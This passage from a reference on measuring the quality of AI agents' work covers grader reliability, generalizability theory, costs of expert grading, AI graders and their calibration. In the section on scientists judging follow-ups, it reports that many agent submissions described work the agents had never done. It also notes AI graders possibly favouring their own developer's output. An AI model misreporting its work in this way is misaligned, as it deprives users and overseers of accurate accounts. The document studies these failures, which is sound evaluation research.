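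The Spearman-Brown formula, rearranged, gives the size of panel for any target. If r is the reliability of one grader and R is the target for the panel, then

graders needed = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

rounded up to a whole person. (The table, and the standard errors further on, are calculations made for this reference.)

| Single-grader reliability | Reliability of a panel of three | Graders for 0.80 | Graders for 0.90 |
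|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.62 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 3 | 6 |

A single poet, peer reviewer or, by the earlier estimates, GDPval or HealthBench grader has a reliability of roughly 0.40 or less. Among the AI benchmarks with published agreement between experts, only PRBench, which has narrowly worded criteria, comes near 0.60. The usual panel of three is therefore too small to grade most individual deliverables reliably. Even a panel reliability of 0.80 is not a very strict standard, because two such panels would rank about one in five pairs of deliverables in opposite orders, as with the snow poems.

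### Judging an agent

An agent's score is an average over many deliverables, so one grader's odd opinion of one report hardly affects it. But the score also depends on which tasks the benchmark happens to include, whether the agent had a good run, and who was in the grader pool. In 1972, Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out generalizability theory, a method for separating such influences. Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, explains that the method estimates a variance for each influence, whereas older test theory combines them all into one error term. A recent tutorial, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), describes the aim as finding out how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to others that the researcher would accept equally.

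For an agent's average grade, there are four main sources of error:

- T, the variance between tasks, because an agent is better at some than at others
- R, the variance between runs, because an agent that repeats a task produces a different deliverable
- S, the variance in graders' severity
- D, the residue, which is the same remainder as in the ICC formulas

If the graders share the work equally,

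error variance = T/tasks + R/runs + S/graders + D/gradings

where each variance is divided by the total number of tasks, runs, graders or gradings in the evaluation. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the agent's score and the one it would get if the evaluator repeated everything endlessly with new tasks, runs and graders. Another grading of the same deliverable reduces only the last term, unless it also brings a new person into the pool. A new task brings a new run and a new grading with it, so it reduces three terms at once.

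### Evidence from schools and the military

Brennan illustrates the theory with a science test in California, where each student did five practical tasks, such as finding out why the fish in a lake were dying. Three graders scored every answer from 0 to 4 with a rubric. The variance of a single score divides as follows:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between students | 0.298 | 29% |
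| Some tasks are harder for everyone | 0.092 | 9% |
| Some tasks suit a particular student | 0.493 | 48% |
| Graders' severity, overall or on one task | 0.005 | Under 1% |
| Residue | 0.148 | 14% |

The graders were consistent, and two graders' scores on the same task would correlate at about 0.84 (calculated for this reference from Brennan's formula). But a student's score on one task, from one grader, had a reliability of only 0.32 as a measure of how well that student does such tasks in general. Five tasks with three graders each gave a reliability of 0.73. Ten tasks with one grader each would give 0.82, with ten gradings per student instead of fifteen. With five tasks, even perfect graders would have raised the reliability to only 0.75.

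In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) found that differences in severity between graders contributed little or nothing to the variance in scores in five sets of data. Much more of the variance arose because particular tasks suited particular people: 48%, 49% and 82% in three school tests, 55% among Marine Corps riflemen and 60% among Navy machinists. A reliability of about 0.80 would require from 8 tasks for the California school test to 35 for the riflemen. For mathematics, Linn, Burton and colleagues (1995), in *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics*, put the number at 9 to 17 tasks, each taking a student one to three hours.

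Graders of agents' work probably contribute far more error than this. The riflemen's examiners marked each step of a job, such as setting up a field telephone, as right or wrong, and the California graders had a fixed rubric for five known tasks. Brennan credits rubrics and training for the small grader error and warns that such small error isn't guaranteed, citing school studies from 1912 in which teachers' marks varied widely. GDPval's experts give an overall preference between two long documents, so they are more like the teachers in those studies.

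An evaluator could reduce the task error by choosing similar tasks, for example only market reports on heating equipment, but the score would then apply only to such reports. For the same reason, T drops out of the formula if a client cares only about the tasks in the benchmark.

### Repeated runs

Some of what these studies counted as task error was inconsistency in students' performance from one occasion to another. Shavelson and colleagues had 26 students do two of the science tasks in May and again in October. Only 32% of the variance came from students being consistently better at one task than the other, while 59% came from students' results on a particular task changing between the two dates. The sample was small, but when the researchers later re-examined their data in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, they concluded that the large task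 error came from both kinds of variation.

Agents are inconsistent too, and researchers can rerun an agent with no memory of its last attempt. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. They ran each of 432 set-ups five times on each task. In 42% of cases, some of the five runs finished and others didn't, and the researchers conclude that comparing set-ups reliably takes about five runs. The agents used fairly small models and had at most 20 minutes, so stronger agents with more time may be more consistent.

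Averaging over many tasks reduces this inconsistency but doesn't remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the programming tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, so a published improvement of two or three points may be due to chance.

For a fixed number of attempts, testing more tasks gives a more precise result than rerunning the same ones. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give an example with 400 attempts, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs. The standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks run four times each than with 10 tasks run forty times each. Reruns become useful once an evaluator has no more tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found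 that when two models answer the same questions, the variation between runs usually exceeds the variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing the models question by question and averaging over many runs lowers the smallest statistically significant difference from about 11 points to between 2 and 4.

Software scores those benchmarks automatically, so a rerun takes little more than computing time. When experts do the grading, every rerun gives them another deliverable to read.

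### More graders or more tasks

Suppose that grades run from 0 to 1 and every agent does the same tasks, so that a task's general difficulty affects all of them alike. Let the variance from tasks that suit a particular agent be 0.06, including differences between runs, and let the residue in the grading be 0.10. One grader's reliability is then 0.06/0.16, or about 0.38, which is realistic for this kind of work. Leaving severity aside for now, an evaluator with 660 gradings could use them in two ways:

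220 tasks, three graders each: √(0.06/220 + 0.10/660) = 0.021, or 2.1 points out of 100

660 tasks, one grader each: √(0.06/660 + 0.10/660) = 0.016, or 1.6 points

If the agent attempts each of the 220 tasks only once, adding graders cannot reduce the error below 1.7 points.

An evaluator who has only 220 tasks can still get the standard error below 2.1 points. Suppose that 0.02 of the 0.06 comes from differences between runs. If the agent does each task three times and a different grader judges each run, the standard error falls to 1.9 points with the same 660 gradings. But no two graders then see the same deliverable, so the evaluator can't measure how well they agree without having a second expert grade a random sample of the deliverables.

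GDPval combines both approaches. Under the same assumptions, its nine comparisons per task give a standard error of 1.6 points, about the same as grading 660 separate tasks once each. The benchmark also publishes a win rate for each of its 44 occupations, based on only five tasks per occupation. By the same calculation, these win rates have a standard error of about 11 points, so a model could easily look strong in one occupation and weak in another by chance.

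### The size of the grader pool

Adding a severity variance of 0.01 means a typical grader is about ten points stricter or more lenient than average. With 220 tasks and three graders per task, the standard error then rises from 2.1 points to 4.9 if the same five people do all the grading, but only to 2.5 if fifty people share the same number of gradings. With five graders, the error can't fall below 4.5 points however many tasks the evaluator adds, because the score depends on how strict those five happen to be.

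Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar limit in automatically scored benchmarks. They studied how consistently 22 benchmarks rank the models inside agents. A model's score depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions, and most of the benchmarks they examined in detail included only two scaffolds. Even infinitely many more tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because the rankings would still depend on those few scaffolds. Rankings of complete agents, meaning a model together with its scaffold, were already very reliable, at 0.94 or higher. The same results can therefore be good enough for a company choosing an agent to buy but poor evidence about which model is best.

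Graders' severity largely cancels out when the same people grade both agents, because a strict grader lowers both scores equally. In the example, the difference between two agents has a standard error of 2.9 points if the same five people grade both, and 7.0 if each agent has its own five graders. Hardy and colleagues point out that this works only if both agents face the same conditions in the same proportions. If a strict grader handles 60 of one agent's deliverables and only 20 of the other's, some of that strictness remains in the difference between their scores.

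A grader's preference for one agent's kind of work doesn't cancel out when two agents are compared. Some graders consistently reward attractive slides, which would help an agent that makes them. If such preferences have a variance of only 0.002, the error in the difference between two agents rises from 2.9 to 4.1 points with a shared pool of five graders. Recruiting more graders reduces this error too.

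### When more graders per item win

Research on AI evaluation has reached opposite conclusions about whether to add items or graders. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend one grader per item. They had professional translators mark the errors in machine translations of 181 documents, with three translators for each document. They then simulated many smaller studies by sampling from these grades, and counted how often one study reproduced every significant difference between systems found in another. For the same total number of gradings, rankings were more stable with one grader per document than with two graders per document and half as many documents. They also advise giving every grader an equal share of the work and having the same person grade all systems' translations of a document.

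Their data show why single gradings can be enough. On a single document, two English–Chinese translators ranked the systems quite differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.29. The correlation rose to 0.85 when each translator's grades were averaged over all the documents they shared, because their disagreements about particular translations mostly averaged out.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It simulated comparisons between two models, using data sets in which many people had judged the same items, for example by rating whether a comment was toxic or a chatbot conversation was safe. On at least one measure, 1,000 judgements or fewer were enough to tell the models apart in every data set, but almost always with more than ten people judging each item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*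 (Homan, Korn and colleagues) found that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 judgements per item can work better than collecting fewer.

The studies disagree because they use people's judgements for different purposes. The translators' grades were the scores, and averaging over more documents reduces the errors in them. In the simulations, people's judgements were the answer key, and a model scored well if its answers matched theirs. If 60% of people find a comment toxic, asking three people will often give a poor estimate of that figure. The best number of people therefore also depended on the measure. Extra people helped most with measures that compare whole distributions of opinion, and often helped little with those that use only the most common answer.

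An agent's average grade is more like the translators' case. Extra graders are more useful when a benchmark reports a result for each deliverable, such as a majority verdict. By the earlier estimates, using one grader per project in the Remote Labor Index would have roughly doubled the automation rate, and adding projects would not have changed that.

Both lines of research are easy to misuse if one forgets that the same people grade many items. An analysis that treats every grading as independent will make small differences look more certain than they are. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulations for a set of comments that people had labelled in batches of 20. When the simulation kept each batch with its own group of people, the number of judgements needed to tell two models apart rose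 from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures.

The number of tasks needed also depends on how large a difference between agents matters. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed the results of public benchmarks with fewer tasks. With an efficient choice of tasks, decisions on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Lite needed 75% of the tasks when the decision rule used a margin of 0 percentage points, 50% with a margin of 5 points, and 25% with a margin of 10. In the worked example, if the same graders assess both agents, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of confirming a five-point lead needs about 1,000 tasks with one grader each, or about 590 with three. Confirming a ten-point lead takes a quarter as many tasks.

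### The human reference

When a benchmark compares agents with professionals, its results also depend on which professionals took part. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes an experiment at Mercor in which 12 licensed accountants worked on four tasks. They had to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations for closing its monthly accounts, and deliver a table of results. Their scores averaged about 37% and ranged from 0 to about 90%. Graders' taste can explain little of this spread, because the accountants had to produce specific figures. Much of it probably came from hidden traps in the tasks, which built on one another so that overlooking one number could ruin a score.

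If the accountants' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, a 95% confidence interval for their average would run from about 21% to 53%, even ignoring the uncertainty from having only four tasks (calculated for this reference). This matters for comparisons with mid-scoring agents, though not with Claude Opus 5, which scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. Barton says AI first passed the average accountant with OpenAI's o3 in spring 2025. If a different dozen accountants had averaged 53%, the first model to pass them might have been GPT-5, which scored about 69%.

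The choice of professionals also affects how to interpret the comparison. Barton calls the participants junior accountants, although they averaged about five and a half years of experience. The people who wrote the tasks had expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. By those estimates, an agent that scored 45% would beat a junior accountant but lose to a mid-level one. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company, which probably lowered their scores.

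GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have one reference deliverable per task. Weak and strong references average out over the tasks if many different professionals supplied them. If differences in professionals' skill typically move the agent's chance of winning by 20 points up or down, these differences give the win rate a standard error of 1.3 points when 220 people supply one reference each, and 3.0 points when 44 people supply five each. Every agent faces the same references, so this error has little effect on the agents' ranking, but it matters for the claim that an agent has caught up with professionals.

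### The cost in expert hours

An expert takes 109 minutes to grade work on a new GDPval task, which Patwardhan and colleagues estimate costs $86 at the median wage for the occupation. They note that experts this experienced would cost more. At that rate, a panel of eight would take about 15 hours to grade a single report and cost nearly $700. The professionals who did the original tasks took 6.7 hours on average and cost $361, so a dependable grade can cost about twice as much as the work.

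The table applies the same rates to three ways of scoring one agent. The errors are calculated from the variances in the worked example and leave out grader severity, so they apply only if the pool of graders is large or the same graders score every agent. The last column gives the lead over another agent that each design has an 80% chance of confirming. Confirming that lead requires grading the other agent's work as well.

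| Design | Grading time | Grading cost | Standard error | Lead it can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 tasks, one grader each | 400 hours | $19,000 | 2.7 points | 11 points |
| 220 tasks, three graders each | 1,200 hours | $57,000 | 2.1 points | 8 points |
| 660 tasks, one grader each | 1,200 hours | $57,000 | 1.6 points | 6 points |

The grading costs the same for 660 tasks with one grader as for 220 with three, but somebody has to create the 440 additional tasks. The reference deliverables alone would take about 3,000 hours and cost $159,000. If an evaluator has to pay for both, the best number of graders per task is

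√((D/T) × (cost of one task / cost of one grading))

With the example's variances and 6.7 hours of work for each reference, the formula gives about 2.5 graders per task, so two or three are a sensible choice for testing a single agent. If seven agents share the tasks, as in the original GDPval study, each task costs a seventh as much per agent and the formula gives 0.9. It is then best to use one grader per deliverable and spend the money saved on more tasks.

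Enlarging the grader pool adds only the cost of recruiting and training more people, because the total grading time stays the same. Five people would need 240 hours each to do 1,200 hours of grading, while fifty would need 24 hours each. A few strict graders would also affect the score much less in a pool of fifty.

Three graders can judge an agent's work on all 240 Remote Labor Index projects in a combined total of about 137 hours, at the original average of 11.4 minutes per verdict. But if better work takes as long to judge as the work in GDPval, the same 720 verdicts will take about 1,300 hours.

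## Can an AI grader replace the experts?

AI graders apply narrow criteria well and often rank agents in roughly the right order. They are less reliable at deciding how much of an agent's work is good enough. In the most direct test so far, they passed more than twice as much of the strongest agents' work as people did.

Besides saving expert hours, an AI grader could remain available to grade newer models. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, found that human evaluation was the best method for open-ended work, but it warns that extending such a benchmark to newer models becomes infeasible once its experts are no longer available.

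### How an AI grader works

An AI grader is usually a language model that receives the task, the deliverable and grading instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes formats that human graders also use, such as choosing the better of two answers or scoring a single answer. It cautions that scores are likely to shift more than comparisons when the model behind the grader changes.

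The simplest AI graders judge only what is in their prompt. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes them from agents that carry out explicit checks. A simple grader could assess the argument in the heat-pump report, while an agent could also open the spreadsheet, recalculate the market size and look up when the subsidies changed. Developers test both kinds of grader on deliverables that experts have already graded.

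### GDPval's grader

Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval's AI grader on GPT-5. It uses software tools to examine an agent's deliverable and a professional's, then returns a win, tie or loss. Its agreement with experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two experts.

Both figures leave out 12 of the 220 public tasks, which the grader often couldn't grade or was less likely to grade reliably. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python, lacked some fonts and struggled with sounds other than speech.

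A gap of five points sounds small, but chance alone produces much of the agreement. The table uses the same kind of assumed splits as before, and assumes that the AI grader gives wins, ties and losses as often as the experts do. The last column is for a program that never opens a file and always prefers the professional's work. (All values were calculated for this reference.)

| Losses, ties, wins | Chance agreement | Weighted kappa, two experts | Weighted kappa, AI and expert | Agreement if the professional always wins |
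|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 10%, 20% | 63% | 0.21 | 0.07 | 75% |
| 60%, 10%, 30% | 55% | 0.35 | 0.24 | 65% |
| 50%, 10%, 40% | 51% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 55% |

With the middle split, the program that grades without looking at the work reaches 65% raw agreement, almost as high as the AI grader's 65.7%. That program is useless for comparing agents because it gives them all a score of zero, so the AI grader's raw agreement proves little.

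Disagreement among the experts also limits how often an AI grader can agree with them. Even a perfect grader, which always gave the verdict most experts would give, would disagree with any expert who held the minority view. If two experts agree 70.8% of the time, ignoring ties, this grader would agree with one expert between 71% and 82% of the time (calculated for this reference). The rate would be 71% if experts were unanimous about some deliverables and evenly split on the rest, and 82% if every deliverable were equally contentious. Comparing the AI with the average verdict of a larger panel would raise this limit and make a good grader easier to recognise.

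The AI grader's errors may also favour particular agents. It agreed with the experts less on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with evidence that models often prefer their own output. Adding more comparisons wouldn't remove a preference for one company's models, whereas it mostly cancels out individual experts' odd opinions.

The developers of Inspect Evals, a benchmark library hosted by the UK AI Security Institute, later ran GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting on the public tasks from Patwardhan and colleagues and sent the results to OpenAI's grader. The average score was 47.3%, give or take 6.2 points, compared with 31.9% for wins alone and 34.6% for wins and ties on OpenAI's leaderboard for GPT-5 at the same setting. The two runs used different tools, so the grader may not be responsible for the whole gap. The margin of 6.2 points comes from resampling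 the AI grader's scores, so it wouldn't reveal a bias that all of those scores share.

### A grader calibrated on weaker agents

The Center for AI Safety published a more demanding test in July 2026. Its grader for the Remote Labor Index was a frontier agent that opened both the AI's and the freelancer's deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. To calibrate it, the center took four older agents (Manus 1.6 Max, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Claude Opus, 4.5 and 4.6) and adjusted a single threshold until the AI's overall pass rate was close to the 3.3% that people had given. It then applied the grader to two new models:

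| Model | Pass rate from people | Pass rate from the AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| Four older agents, used for calibration | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

If these rates cover all 240 projects, the AI grader passed 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables and people passed 15. People therefore rejected at least 28 of the 43 deliverables that the AI grader passed (calculated for this reference). The center reports similar inflation at other reasonable thresholds.

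The grader was much better at ranking the models. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. The center concludes that the grader is useful for tracking relative progress. That is reasonable for large differences, but the test covered only a handful of models. The grader put GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 less than one point apart, so it would be little help in choosing between them.

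An AI grader could miss errors like GPT-5.5's malformed 3D model of a bathroom, which came with an attractive picture. To catch the mismatch, a grader has to open the 3D model in design software and inspect its geometry. Today's agents are weak at operating such software, so an AI grader has the same limitations as the agents it grades.

A made-up example shows why the calibration didn't reveal this weakness. Suppose that 100 deliverables from older agents include 3 good ones, 2 that look good but have a hidden fault, and 95 obvious failures. A grader that can't detect hidden faults might pass 60% of the 5 that look good, or 3, which is as many as careful experts would pass. Suppose that newer agents then produce 7 good deliverables, 23 with hidden faults and 70 obvious failures. The same grader would pass 60% of the 30 that look good, or 18, when it should pass 7.

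The second AI that criticised the new agents' drafts may have made this worse. It requested changes until it approved the draft or the budget ran out, so the remaining faults were often ones it had missed. A similar AI grader would probably miss them too.

Matching the experts' overall pass rate on older work is therefore weak evidence that an AI grader will work on newer agents. Evaluators should check that the AI and the experts pass the *same* deliverables, and repeat the check for each stronger agent. No one seems to have published a repeat of the center's test with a newer grader, which might operate the design software better.

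### Grading text with a rubric

AI graders do better when the work is text and experts have written the rubric. In APEX-Agents, described earlier, the AI grader matched experts' marks on 98.5% of narrow criteria. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) compared five ways of setting up an AI grader on material that experts had graded: school essays, answers about biology, chatbots' responses to harmful requests, and records of agents trying to order DNA.

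In the simplest method, the AI received the whole rubric and gave a grade in one step. The other methods had an AI rewrite the rubric, checked items one at a time, split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, or used software to optimise the instructions. The simplest method was usually the most accurate. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, its grades differed from the experts' by an average of 13% of the scale for essays, 12% for biology, 10% for harmful requests and 4% for DNA orders. Splitting the rubric raised the error on harmful requests from 10% to 24%. Narrow items may help people agree, but an AI's weighted total can still differ from the experts' overall grade.

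These error figures need a baseline, just as raw agreement does. On the DNA task, four models had exactly the same error, 18.8%, when they used the optimised instructions, probably because all four gave every record the same grade. If so, a grader can ignore the work and still be off by only 19% of the scale, so an error of 13% on another task may be less impressive than it sounds.

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts, three for the essays and three for biology. The non-experts' errors were 16% for the essays and 19% for biology. GPT-4.1's advantage held up in the strictest analysis for essays but not for biology. The model cost less than a thousandth as much as the non-experts, and Dev and colleagues recommend using AI graders to replace or supplement them. The recommendation doesn't extend to experts, because they didn't measure how far another expert's grades would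 have been from the expert grade. The AI graders were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### When AI graders agree with one another

A panel of different AI models should at least reduce the effect of any one model's quirks. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used four models, from the GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini families, to grade financial documents such as fund reports. The models agreed on 89.5% of yes/no criteria, with a kappa of 0.76, which is higher than that of any group of human experts on the agent benchmarks described earlier.

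Part of this agreement comes from the method. Wang and colleagues revised or removed criteria on which two evaluators, who could both be AI models, had a kappa below 0.75. Each AI also graded everything three times, and the 0.76 compares each AI's majority verdicts, which removes much of the variation between its three gradings.

AI graders can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Models learn from similar text, and four graders that can't open a 3D file will all miss the same fault. Suppose the variance in each AI model's grades consists of one unit from quality as experts see it, one unit from a bias that all the models share, and half a unit from independent error. Any two models' grades will correlate at 2/2.5, or 0.80. But even the average of a thousand such graders will correlate at only 0.71 with the experts' view, because averaging doesn't remove the shared bias (calculated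 for this reference). The students who graded poems showed a similar pattern, as their panel was highly reliable but its grades hardly matched the poets'.

FinProBench has some evidence against self-preference among AI graders. Wang and colleagues found that leaving out each company's grader in turn made little difference. The AI panel also ranked documents by human professionals first, with an average of 73.7 points out of 100, while the three agents averaged between 69.6 and 70.3. But the confidence intervals overlap, and an AI had derived the criteria from other professionals' documents of the same type, which may favour writing that follows professional conventions. The kappa of 0.76 shows that the criteria are clear to AI models, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no independent practitioners graded the work, so we don't yet know whether experts would give the same grades.

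### Scientists judge follow-ups to their own papers

For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and approved detailed rubrics for them. Nine agents each attempted every follow-up, and GPT-6 Astra graded the resulting papers, code and logs. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the rubric for integrity, often because they described work that the agent had never done.

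To check the grader, Lee and colleagues sent the scientists who wrote each original paper three anonymous AI-written follow-ups to it. They split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms and looked for each one in the rubric. Where a rubric item covered a criticism, they compared the grader's verdict with the scientist's.

| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | AI agreed, where covered |
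|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal of the follow-up? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What major weaknesses would a reviewer raise? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Is its quality or impact close to the original's? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The automated grading reproduced about 78% of the major weaknesses but only 48% of the criticisms about quality and impact (calculated for this reference by multiplying the last two columns). One scientist complained that the papers "do not take the reader's hand and walk them through the findings". Another objected that a paper summarised earlier research without explaining how it motivated the new method. The AI had confidently given that paper full credit on two items about its use of the literature, because the paper included the comparisons with earlier methods.

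The perfect result in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the comparison starts from the scientists' criticisms. A grader that marked every item as failed would match nearly all of them. The comparison measures how many real faults the AI finds, but not how often it faults work that a scientist would accept. No submission was good enough to pass, so the study also couldn't test whether the AI would recognise a passing one.

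Self-preference is also hard to rule out. GPT-6 Astra was both the grader and the highest-scoring agent, but the scientists read only papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so their comments can't be used to check whether GPT-6 Astra scored its own work too highly.

Lee and colleagues also had two AI models grade the same 52 submissions four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. But Claude was more consistent on individual rubric items. This can happen because a submission passes only if it meets every item, so a few changed marks can reverse the overall grade.

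### Testing whether an AI can take a grader's place

High agreement doesn't by itself settle whether an AI is good enough, since human graders also disagree. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the AI with each human grader in turn. The test needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 graded items:

1. Set aside one person's grades.
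2. For each item, check whether the AI's grade or that person's is closer to the grades of the remaining people.
3. Count a win for the AI if its share of items on which it is at least as close is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the extra cost of human grading.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. If the AI wins against at least half of them, it can replace a human grader.

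In their experiments, at least one AI model passed the test on nine of ten data sets. But the test rewards agreement with the other graders, which isn't always desirable. An AI that passed the heat-pump report, as the consultant and the analyst did, would do better on the test than the sales director, who raised the most useful objection. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for tasks where minority opinions matter.

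Their test requires the same people to grade every item, which is rarely possible with long deliverables. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human grades for each item, replaces one at random with the AI's grade and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the AI passes if the data show with 95% confidence that disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by less than 10%.

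GDPval's grader would probably fail. In a panel of two experts and the AI, one of the three pairs is two experts, who disagree by 29.2% on GDPval's measure. The other two pairs include the AI and disagree by 34.3%. The average is 32.6%, or about 12% more than for three experts. (This was calculated for this reference and assumes that the AI uses wins, ties and losses about as often as the experts do.)

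Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. With one standard prompting method, the models passed in 35% of the model and data set combinations, and with the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 data sets, while two versions of GPT-5.6 passed on eight and nine of 17. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about persuasion. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

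The test has limits that matter for agents' work. When people hardly agree, replacing one of them with a random grader does little harm, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test if human agreement is below 0.2. The Remote Labor Index's pass/fail verdicts, with an estimated kappa of 0.14 to 0.36, might not qualify. The test also can't detect a bias that the AI shares with the human graders. A pass applies only to the kind of work tested, so a grader that passed on the older agents' deliverables could still have failed on GPT-5.5's.

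### Combining AI grades with a small expert sample

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between AI and experts. The AI can grade everything while experts grade a random sample, which then serves to correct the AI's average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out one such method, called prediction-powered inference:

corrected score = AI's average on all deliverables − average of (AI's grade − expert's grade) on the sample

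If the AI passes 18% of an agent's work and its pass rate on the sample is 12 points higher than the experts', the corrected score is 6%. The correction removes the AI's bias on average, however large that bias is.

The expert sample has to come from the agent under test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluations treat AI verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections, and uses the AI's error rates instead. In its basic form, such a correction is

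true pass rate = (AI's pass rate − false pass rate) / (share of good work passed − false pass rate)

In the made-up example above, the AI passed 60% of the older agents' good work and 1.2% of their bad work. Using those rates to correct the newer agents' 18% pass rate gives 29%, but the true rate is 7%. The correction makes the score less accurate because it uses the old false pass rate of 1.2%, which has risen to 15% as hidden faults have become more common.

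An unbiased score can still be imprecise. If AI and expert grades are equally spread out, prediction-powered inference beats simply averaging the experts' grades only when the two correlate above 0.5. For GDPval's grader, the middle row of the earlier table implies a correlation of about 0.26, and the method would need roughly 50% *more* expert grades than ignoring the AI altogether. Giving the AI's grades less weight avoids that loss, but would save only about 7% of the expert grades. The APEX-Agents grader is accurate enough for the method to work well. With its error rate, one expert mark would be worth about 13 without the AI. (These figures were calculated for this reference. They assume that AI grades are practically free and that marks are independent.)

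Another approach is to use the AI only where it is likely to be right. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applies this to comparisons of chatbots' answers, where GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences 68% of the time. The paper trains a second model to predict which comparisons the AI and people will agree on.

When an agent's work seldom passes, an AI grader may be most useful for choosing which projects experts should grade. For example, the AI grader passed 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects. Experts could grade all 43 and a random 60 of the 197 that it failed. If the AI wrongly failed 1% of those 197, the estimated pass rate would have a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, half the error from having experts grade 103 projects chosen at random (calculated for this reference). Experts need to grade some of the failed projects to estimate how many the AI wrongly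 failed.

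## When experts agree, are they right?

The methods for correcting an AI grader all treat the experts' grades as correct, but experts can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the manufacturer asks an agent for a spreadsheet that forecasts the profits of a Polish sales office. The spreadsheet has clear headings, colour-coded sections and a chart, and it shows a yearly profit of €200,000. Three professionals each give it an 8. None recalculates the totals, so none notices that the formula for costs stops one row early and leaves out €350,000 in salaries. With those salaries included, the forecast is a loss of €150,000 a year.

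The graders' agreement gives no hint of this. Suppose that every spreadsheet in a batch has one serious fault, and that each grader has a probability d of noticing it and failing the spreadsheet, independently of the others. Two graders then give the same verdict with probability

agreement = d² + (1 − d)²

Two graders working independently agree on 82% of faulty spreadsheets if each notices nine faults in ten, and also on 82% if each notices one in ten. A majority of three would fail 97% of the spreadsheets in the first case but only 3% in the second (calculated for this reference). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can also mislead, because it is 1 if all the graders catch the obvious faults in a batch and all miss the hidden ones.

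### What graders have time to check

GDPval's experts grade a new task in about a quarter of the time it takes to do, and the Remote Labor Index's graders spend minutes on projects that took freelancers days. Nobody can rebuild the work in that time, so graders must choose what to check. People with the same training will often make the same choice, such as reading the summary and glancing at the charts, and so miss the same faults. Scientific reviewers have a similar problem. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that they seldom have the data or code behind an analysis, and wouldn't realistically have time to check it if they did.

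Short grading times matter more for work like GPT-5.5's bathroom than for the corrupted files that earlier agents submitted. Spreadsheets may also be getting harder to check. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) warns that AI makes a spreadsheet's hidden structure harder to inspect because it generates formulas that no one has had to understand. AI may make fewer typing errors, but it can repeat a wrong formula consistently, which leaves no odd-looking cell for a grader to notice.

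Graders may also become less alert as agents improve. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that errors become rarer as accuracy rises, and that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as the AI becomes more accurate.

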